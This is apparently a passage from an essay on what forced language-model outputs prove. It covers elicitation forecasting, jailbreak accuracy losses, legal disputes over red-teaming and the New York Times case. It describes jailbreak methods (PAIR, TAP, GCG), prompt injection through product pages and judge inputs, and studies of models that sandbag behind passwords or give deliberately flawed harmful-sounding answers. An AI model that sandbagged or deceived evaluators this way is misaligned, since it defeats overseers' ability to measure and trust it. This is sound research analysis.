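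### A dispute over plot summaries

Another study of books is disputed mainly over missing controls. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books, sampled 100 replies to each summary, and compared all the replies with the book. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

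Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the percentage but accepts the long passages as real extraction. Cooper, who also co-wrote the study of commercial models described above, has two main objections. First, the percentage counts words in matches as short as five words, while researchers normally require about 37. Second, GPT-4o wrote each summary from the passage itself, at about half its length and in the same order, so the summary may have supplied much of the wording.

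Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt. Cooper uses an invented example to show how text can get past this filter. If a summary in the prompt mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a model could write an eight-word phrase that matches the book exactly without copying five consecutive words from the summary.

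Cooper also complained that the study did not report how long the matches were. A version of the paper that gives the lengths partly supports both sides. When the models had trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels and the test books were by other authors, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But long runs in GPT-4o's replies covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which a summary can't account for. The models had clearly memorised a great deal of some books, but for most of the others it is hard to tell from the percentage how much they had memorised.

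The existing controls don't resolve this. Liu and colleagues compared replies with unrelated books and found few matches, but this measures coincidence, not what a summary of the right passage reveals. They also trained the models on synthetic stories instead of real novels, tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*, and described the gains as marginal. According to Cooper, however, GPT-4o's coverage of the book roughly tripled, from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest match stayed at 18 words.

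The missing experiment is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, using the same kind of summaries, and to report the matches by length. If an old book had 85% coverage and comparable new books had 30%, most of the old book's coverage would reflect memorisation. If the new books had 80%, the summaries and ordinary prediction would explain nearly all of it. In either case, the new books should have no matching runs of 50 words or more.

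Claims and behaviours are harder to test, because there is no original text to compare with the reply. One possible control is to search equally hard for prompts that produce a different target. For example, Li and colleagues found prompts that made a model support common misconceptions. They could run the same search with true answers as targets, and again with false claims that nobody believes. If the search reached all three kinds of target equally easily, we would learn little about the model from the misconceptions. If the misconceptions needed much less prompting than the other false claims, the model probably learned them in training.

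## Does a forced output predict what ordinary users will see?

A model can be capable of producing an output that ordinary users never see. Someone who has forced an output might use it to claim that the model can produce such output, that it tends to, or that it will in ordinary use. Each claim needs different evidence. A single successful prompt supports at most the first claim, and sometimes none of them.

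### Ability, tendency and use

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it successfully). A single success can establish competence if neither luck nor the prompt explains it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because a model may have an ability and not show it.

A model's propensity, or tendency, is what it usually does when it could do something else. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adapts the statistics of school testing to measure propensities such as risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on unfamiliar subjects. It finds that systems with similar capabilities can perform differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differ.

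Elicitation probability, written e(x) for a prompt x, makes the three claims more precise. The model can produce a behaviour if e(x) is high for at least one prompt that does not supply the result. Its tendency is the average of e(x) over a stated range of ordinary prompts. What happens in use depends on the prompts x₁ to xₙ that people actually send, and the expected number of occurrences is

e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ)

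Li and colleagues got a model to support the vampire misconception using a piece of horror fiction. They found one prompt with a high e(x), which is weak evidence of the average e(x) over ordinary questions about vampires.

### From a small probability to a daily count

Suppose the average elicitation probability is one in a million per query, and people send ten million queries a day. The expected number of occurrences is

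10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 10 a day

If the queries are independent, the chance of a day without any occurrence is about 1 in 22,000. Yet a pre-release trial of 1,000 queries would have had only a 0.1% chance of detecting the behaviour.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that checking one reply per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

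A language model judged these replies, so some of the increase may come from false positives, which become more likely with more samples.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Developers can't test a model on as many queries as it will receive in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query in a smaller sample is to elicit a given output, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. Their method needs prompts drawn at random from the expected queries, whereas ARCA, from earlier work led by Jones, searches for prompts.

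They first convert each elicitation probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log e(x))

A higher score means a higher probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail approximately follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives

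ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

and convert this score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

For example, if one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, then on this line each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The forecast probability is about 0.2% (10⁻²·⁶⁷) for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) for the most dangerous of 100,000. This forecast can be made even if no prompt in the original test produced the behaviour.

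To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on much larger sets. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the tail.

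| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The tail fit underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

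Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because the network can compute it in a single pass. But a model can give the same information in many other words, and Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17, but the test was limited to the substances for which no early query had worked more than half the time.

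Repeated sampling requires many samples when the behaviour is rare. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They change a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model relative to the changed one. If the changed model is a thousand times more likely to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This method gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

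They also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the probability. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million. The most effective of 25 rewordings, none written as an attack, raised it to 19%. A forecast therefore needs many wordings of the same request, in roughly the proportions people use them.

### Why an optimised prompt cannot enter the forecast

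In a daily count, each prompt matters in proportion to how often people send it. If f(x) is the share of n daily queries that consist of prompt x, then

expected occurrences = n × Σ f(x)e(x)

A search program such as GCG maximises e(x) regardless of f(x). Suppose it finds a prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.9. If that were the average across ten million queries a day, the behaviour would occur nine million times a day. But if ordinary users would type the prompt once in 10¹⁵ queries, it adds only about 0.000000009 occurrences a day. They would type a string of 20 random-looking tokens even less often. By contrast, a common question that makes up one query in 1,000 and produces the behaviour once in 10,000 replies adds one occurrence a day.

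Adding the optimised prompt's score to the ten highest would not work either. Those ten scores show how often dangerous prompts turn up because they come from a random sample, whereas a prompt found by search shows only that one exists. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find behaviours "too rare to ever come up in practice". It can also miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck.

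Readable prompts from investigator agents are closer to ordinary use, because the agents can be trained to favour natural wording. But text that a language model scores as natural still isn't a sample of what users send, and the investigator has searched specifically for prompts that produce the chosen output.

The calculation changes if people start sharing an optimised prompt. If a model receives ten million queries a day, and one in a million comes from someone pasting in a prompt that elicits the output with probability 0.9, the output will appear about nine times a day. The uncertain part is then how many people will use the prompt, which can't be found by testing the model. Optimised prompts are still useful for studying attackers, but forecasting attacks requires evidence about how attackers behave.

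### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can test a new model on prompts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept the beginning of each conversation, removed the old model's next reply and had the new model write one. They then used a grader model to estimate how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real replies.

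They compared this method with prompts that OpenAI had selected for causing earlier models to misbehave. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the selected prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying conversations gave the correct direction 92% of the time on the same categories. The selected prompts were real user messages, so prompts from an optimiser would probably be an even worse guide to ordinary use.

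Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it did better on 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. Its worst forecast was for a behaviour called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

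Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replaying conversations also makes a model less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. The main obstacle for outsiders is access. OpenAI acknowledges that user conversations are private and that independent evaluators generally can't see them. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and got weaker but still informative forecasts.

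### The cost of a jailbreak in accuracy

A forced answer can also be worse than what the model could normally produce. This is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because checking the answers takes expertise and there is often no unrestricted version of the model to compare against. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse questions with known answers, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals.

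They created the refusals in three ways. They gave some models a system prompt that forbade a subject, such as biology or mathematics, and further trained others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing safety training. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

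The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only replies in which the model attempted an answer, so remaining refusals do not increase the tax. Without restrictions, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. A tax of 91% reduces that to about 8%. The table shows the reported losses for this model when a system prompt forbade the subject.

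| Jailbreak | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Added instruction to answer the forbidden questions | None on school mathematics or biology |
| Further training on ordinary answers | Little on either |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt | Little on either |
| PAIR | Up to 91% on school mathematics, over 80% on the hardest competition problems |
| TAP | Over 40% on the hardest competition problems, more on school mathematics |
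| Translation into another language | Over 40% on the hardest competition problems |

Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the restrictions had not removed the model's ability to solve the problems. The other jailbreaks caused the losses. PAIR's proposer rewrites the prompt and may change the question, so some wrong answers may be correct answers to a different problem. The researchers also tried a version with instructions not to change the question.

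How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to over 99% of the reworded problems, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. An attack success rate that counts every attempted answer would not reflect this loss.

The jailbreak tax is smaller on some newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

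The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the difference. In the Claude study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and weaker models often failed because they could not decode the question. The losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task with tools, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. A jailbroken answer from a strong model is better evidence of its ability than it used to be, but can still understate what the model can do on complex work.

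*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that some models respond to jailbreaks with instructions that sound harmful but contain subtle errors. Every jailbreak judge in the study counted these replies as successful attacks, although they did not contain the dangerous information or show whether the model could have provided it.

Further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. Another team tried to identify which of five models were underperforming, and classified only one correctly. When allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. But training on just one correct example from the same kind of task restored full ability in every underperforming model. Anyone who wants to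 show that a model lacks an ability should therefore try training it as well as prompting it.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can also test elicitation on models whose secrets they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use certain information but deny having it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender. A separate model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

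| Type of method | Result when asking about the secret directly |
|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply, or having the model write the user's next message | Over 90% success for the instruction and gender, much less for the secret word |
| Reading the model's internal activations | Some improvement for the instruction and gender, little for the secret word |
| Adding noise to activations or sampling more randomly | Largely ineffective |
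| Giving many examples of revealed secrets | Largely ineffective |

The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, had a 50% chance of guessing the gender correctly, and was allowed five guesses at the instruction. But the partial replies did not contain the answer, so the prompt could not have supplied it the way an optimised prompt might. The researchers also ran the activation-reading methods on the original models. These runs gave the auditor no useful information, except about the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

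An audit of this kind shows that a method can recover something present in a model. But the success rate may not apply to other models, because it depends on how the researchers planted the secret. In *AuditBench*, the investigator identified hidden behaviours 35.5% of the time through ordinary chat, and 58% of the time with a tool that had another model write many varied text openings for the tested model to continue. With that tool, the success rate was as high as 86.6% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool gave little or no improvement on the most resistant models, which had learned from example conversations.

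The planted behaviour may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. If an audit finds nothing in one of the other six, the method may not be at fault.

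*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoids this problem by studying knowledge that nobody planted for the experiment. Chinese developers train models such as Qwen3 to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers but occasionally give correct ones, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

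The researchers compared replies to 90 questions with a list of facts checked by other models. The most reliable ways to get more truthful answers were to have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, show it examples of truthful answers, and train it on honesty in unrelated subjects. None of these methods removed every false answer.

In this case, the forced output is good evidence of what the model knows but poorly predicts what users will see. Someone who asks about Tiananmen Square in an ordinary chat may well get a refusal or a false answer, even though the model can give a correct one. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that produced many false answers, so their results do not show how often this happens across all conversations.

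### Evidence for each claim

The evidence needed depends on which claim someone wants to make.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | A correct result, checked against known answers or by an expert, that chance and the prompt cannot explain | A judge's opinion that a reply looks harmful |
| The model tends to do this | Many sampled replies to ordinary prompts in varied wording, with other models or the opposite behaviour for comparison | A prompt chosen because it worked |
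| The model will do this in use | A measured rate on prompts from recent use, a tail forecast for rarer cases, and a check after release | A success rate on optimised prompts |

Showing that a behaviour will not happen takes far more data than showing that it can. If none of N independently drawn replies shows the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million replies without a case. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four models. Even if one model had produced all of them without showing the behaviour, the rate could still be as high as 2.3 per million, or about 23 occurrences a day at ten million daily queries.

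## How research rules and law separate testing from attack

Four people might use the same technique to make a model produce a chosen sentence: a tester under contract to the developer, an independent researcher with an ordinary account, a user experimenting in their own session, and someone who plants text for another person's assistant to read. The rules for each depend mainly on who agreed to the attempt and who could be hurt by it.

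| Person | Permission | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted tester | The developer's, within an agreed scope | Few people, unless the findings leak |
| Independent researcher | An ordinary account, usually under terms that forbid jailbreaks | The public, if a working prompt for something dangerous gets out |
| User in their own session | An ordinary account under the same terms | Often nobody else, but sometimes a business, a rights holder or a person the output depicts |
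| Third party who plants text | None from the person whose assistant reads it | That person, and the third party's competitors |

A contracted tester who keeps to the agreed scope has permission, so the testing is not an attack. Planting text to steer an assistant is an attack, because the person relying on the assistant never agreed to it. Independent researchers and ordinary users are harder to judge, because a researcher may break the terms of use to warn the public about a real danger, and a user may break them without hurting anyone.

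### Text planted for someone else's assistant

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) tested a commercial form of prompt injection, in which a seller adds text to its own product page to influence a shopping assistant. They gave Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They used GCG to optimise text in one machine's entry. The target output was the number 1 followed by that machine's name.

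The model almost never recommended the researchers' first target, a $199 machine. After 100 rounds of the search, the machine was its top recommendation, and the reply described it as relatively inexpensive. The text was less reliable when the researchers shuffled the list. In 200 such trials, it raised the machine's rank about 40% of the time and made no difference about 60% of the time. For an $89 machine that usually came second, the text helped about as often as it hurt. Shuffling the list during the search as well improved the results for both machines.

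These results come from an old model and assume the assistant has already retrieved the seller's page, so they are more useful for showing who has not given permission. Kumar and Lakkaraju describe the seller's aim as benign and compare it with search engine optimisation, which means editing websites to rank higher in search results. The seller is entitled to edit its own page, but the shopper asked for an affordable machine and did not agree to let a seller choose the answer, and rival sellers lose sales.

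The comparison with search engine optimisation is fair if the seller describes the product in a way a model can understand, but much weaker if the added text tells the shopper nothing and only influences the model. In the later setup of *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), the planted text has to raise a product's rank, sound natural and be hard to flag, though a seller would have no reason to hide text that customers had agreed to.

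Model judges can be steered in the same way. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Shi, Yuan and colleagues optimised text that a contestant could add to an answer to make a judge model prefer that answer to the others. A contestant normally can't see the competing answers, so the researchers used substitutes written by a model. Contestants may write what they like in their own answers, but neither the organiser nor the other contestants have agreed to let a contestant decide the verdict.

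### Terms of use and computer-misuse law

For anyone without a contract, permission comes from the developer's terms of use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy at the time named "adversarial testing", which could be read to cover even a search for a harmless string. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reported that probing for harmful outputs still violated developers' usage policies.

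Researchers have more freedom with open models, because they can run the search on their own computers and have no account to lose. The model's licence can still restrict them. According to Longpre and colleagues, the licence for Llama 2 ends if someone uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

Breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime. The usual penalty is a suspended account, although the company may also sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist repeatedly lost access to Midjourney while checking whether its image generator copied existing works. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. Their account relies partly on informal discussions among people who chose to do this research, so it leaves out anyone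 the terms had already discouraged.

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could use it against researchers who access a model in an unintended way. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had an improper purpose but had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

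By the same reasoning, a customer who types a forbidden prompt into a chatbot they are allowed to use has probably not broken this law. But the court left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a computer off limits. The content obtained may also matter, since a prompt that extracts another customer's data is much closer to ordinary hacking than one that makes the model recite a poem.

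Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover researchers who test whether a language model will produce biased or false claims. It also does not stop a company from suing them.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Petitioners asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption so that researchers could study bias and other problems in generative AI. In October 2024, the office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The office accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms and their ability to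 lock researchers out, rather than from section 1201.

The decision therefore gave researchers no new protection, but it did not make jailbreaking illegal either. It is still unsettled whether refusal training or a safety classifier counts as a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes a related ruling from December 2025, in which Judge Sidney Stein in New York held that crawling a website against its robots.txt instructions does not violate the ban on circumvention. Robots.txt instructions and terms of use do not themselves block access, whereas a classifier that blocks replies is more like a lock.

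### Did the New York Times hack ChatGPT?

The best-known dispute over a forced output comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included more than a hundred examples of what it called memorised articles. The newspaper's lawyers explain in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024) that it obtained these examples by giving GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of an article.

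In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's lawsuit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's claim that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use, and still had to supply parts of the articles. It added that normal people do not use its products this way.

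These objections raise different questions. Breaking the terms concerns permission. The number of attempts shows how rarely the output appears, which matters for ordinary use but is little evidence of where the text came from. Supplying parts of the articles matters for authorship, but only to the extent that the prompt can explain the output.

OpenAI used the word "hack" in the motion but based its request for dismissal on other grounds, such as the time limit for suing and its lack of knowledge of specific infringements. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. Longpre and colleagues overstate the point when they say OpenAI sought dismissal because the newspaper's research was hacking.

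The New York Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It argued that it had to test the model because OpenAI does not disclose its training data. It also disputed OpenAI's claim about normal users, citing reports that people had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

Judge Stein let key parts of the case continue in April 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he found that the publishers' many examples, together with their allegations of widely publicised infringement by users, made it plausible that users were infringing copyright. He did not decide whether they were, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations could support a claim. The newspaper's examples still counted towards plausibility, despite how it had obtained them.

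The two sides then fought over access to records of real conversations. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a further order, in March, for 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and news articles.

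OpenAI used the first set of logs in September 2026 when it asked for judgment without a trial. The table gives the results OpenAI reported in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The publishers include the New York Times and four other news plaintiffs.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations by OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
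| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | Over 68,000 replies | None |
| Adversarial prompts for 19 articles by OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Forced reproduction by experts for three of the publishers | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of articles, and under 4.4% of the text of those |

The first result is about one reproduction per 830,000 conversations, and the publishers' own experts calculated similar or lower rates. If the sample is representative, ordinary users very rarely see long verbatim passages. But the rate covers only verbatim copying, and the publishers also object to close summaries. At ten million conversations a day, this rate would still produce about 12 reproductions daily.

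If the 2.6% share held for the Times alone, it would amount to about 157,000 of its six million articles. The publishers' experts obtained only parts of the articles, and they used models and settings unavailable to the public. The forced results are therefore poor evidence of what readers normally see, but they are still relevant to whether the models contain the articles. OpenAI's own expert also used adversarial prompts, so the company evidently accepts them as a way to measure something.

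In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and mischaracterising its stored logs, which they say forced them and the court to accept the sample of 20 million. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers were waiting for a decision on that motion, so they did not ask in September for judgment against OpenAI over its outputs.

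PPC Land also reports that the experts identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, which matches the combined size of the two sets of logs. On those figures, the rate was no higher in the older logs than in the first 20 million, although the experts may have searched the two sets differently.

On August 6, 2026, Judge Stein refused to let the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers allege deeper involvement by Microsoft in training OpenAI's models, Whitford reports in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (2026). In October, the publishers argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had to prove that there was no market harm, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

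Judge Stein approved 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. Five days later, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge had yet to consider the central question of whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. A ruling on fair use may not settle whether the newspaper's prompting was legitimate.

### Who answers for a simple prompt

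A German court has ruled more directly on who is responsible for a model's output. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that the user who writes a prompt produces the output and is therefore responsible for it.

The Munich Regional Court rejected that argument on November 11, 2025. It held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data, built the models and operated them, while the users' simple prompts had not determined the content. The court also found that the models had memorised the lyrics, since the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that both the memorisation and the outputs infringed copyright. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next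 steps. The judgment was not final when issued.

The ruling goes against the view that a forced output is always attributable to the prompt's author. Its reasoning fits a request for the lyrics of a named song, where the user supplies a title and the model supplies the text, but would be much harder to apply to a 256-token prompt optimised to produce 15 random digits. The New York Times examples lie in between, because the prompts contained the beginnings of the articles but not the passages that followed.

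The Munich case also shows why developers can't rely on terms of use to pass all responsibility to users. A company may forbid users to request copyrighted lyrics and suspend those who do, but its terms don't bind the songwriter, who never agreed to them.

### A safe harbour for independent research

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to punish good-faith research. Under their legal safe harbour, developers would treat such research as authorised under computer-misuse law, waive conflicting terms of use and agree not to sue. A separate technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, because researchers who lose access to the model can't continue testing it even if they are safe from lawsuits.

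In return, researchers would test only systems within the agreed scope, avoid harming users and report what they found promptly. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as access to other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves who was acting in good faith.

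Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain the protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that it would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, so someone who misused a finding would lose it. This is convincing for lawsuits, where there is time to examine the evidence, but less so for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to cut off a suspicious user. For suspensions, they suggest letting universities and other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance, or having independent reviewers hear appeals. They acknowledge that advance approval would achieve little if companies accepted only a few partners.

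OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found it unclear what these terms covered. For example, a researcher trying to make a model endorse a false claim might reasonably wonder whether that counts as vulnerability research.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find a dangerous jailbreak still have no good way to report it. Both have an interest in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. The essay is partly their own complaint, but much of it concerns published rules that others can check.

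They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's grading against criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents.

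The agreements do serve a purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to indefinite secrecy. They propose that researchers keep harmful outputs and full prompts private but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

Anthropic has since opened a different kind of programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. The programme is evidence that open reporting can work for jailbreaks, although the company may reasonably want stricter rules for jailbreaks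 involving weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they run. Google says that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Both may be right. A developer can often block a known technique long before it fixes the underlying weakness, so the time a full fix takes is a poor reason to refuse reports.

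They also tried two of Google's reporting tools. One lets users mark a reply as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, with no promise of action. Neither lets users describe the method behind a jailbreak. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper sent a report there in October 2025 with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

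Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. This explanation is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it applies to any particular unanswered report.

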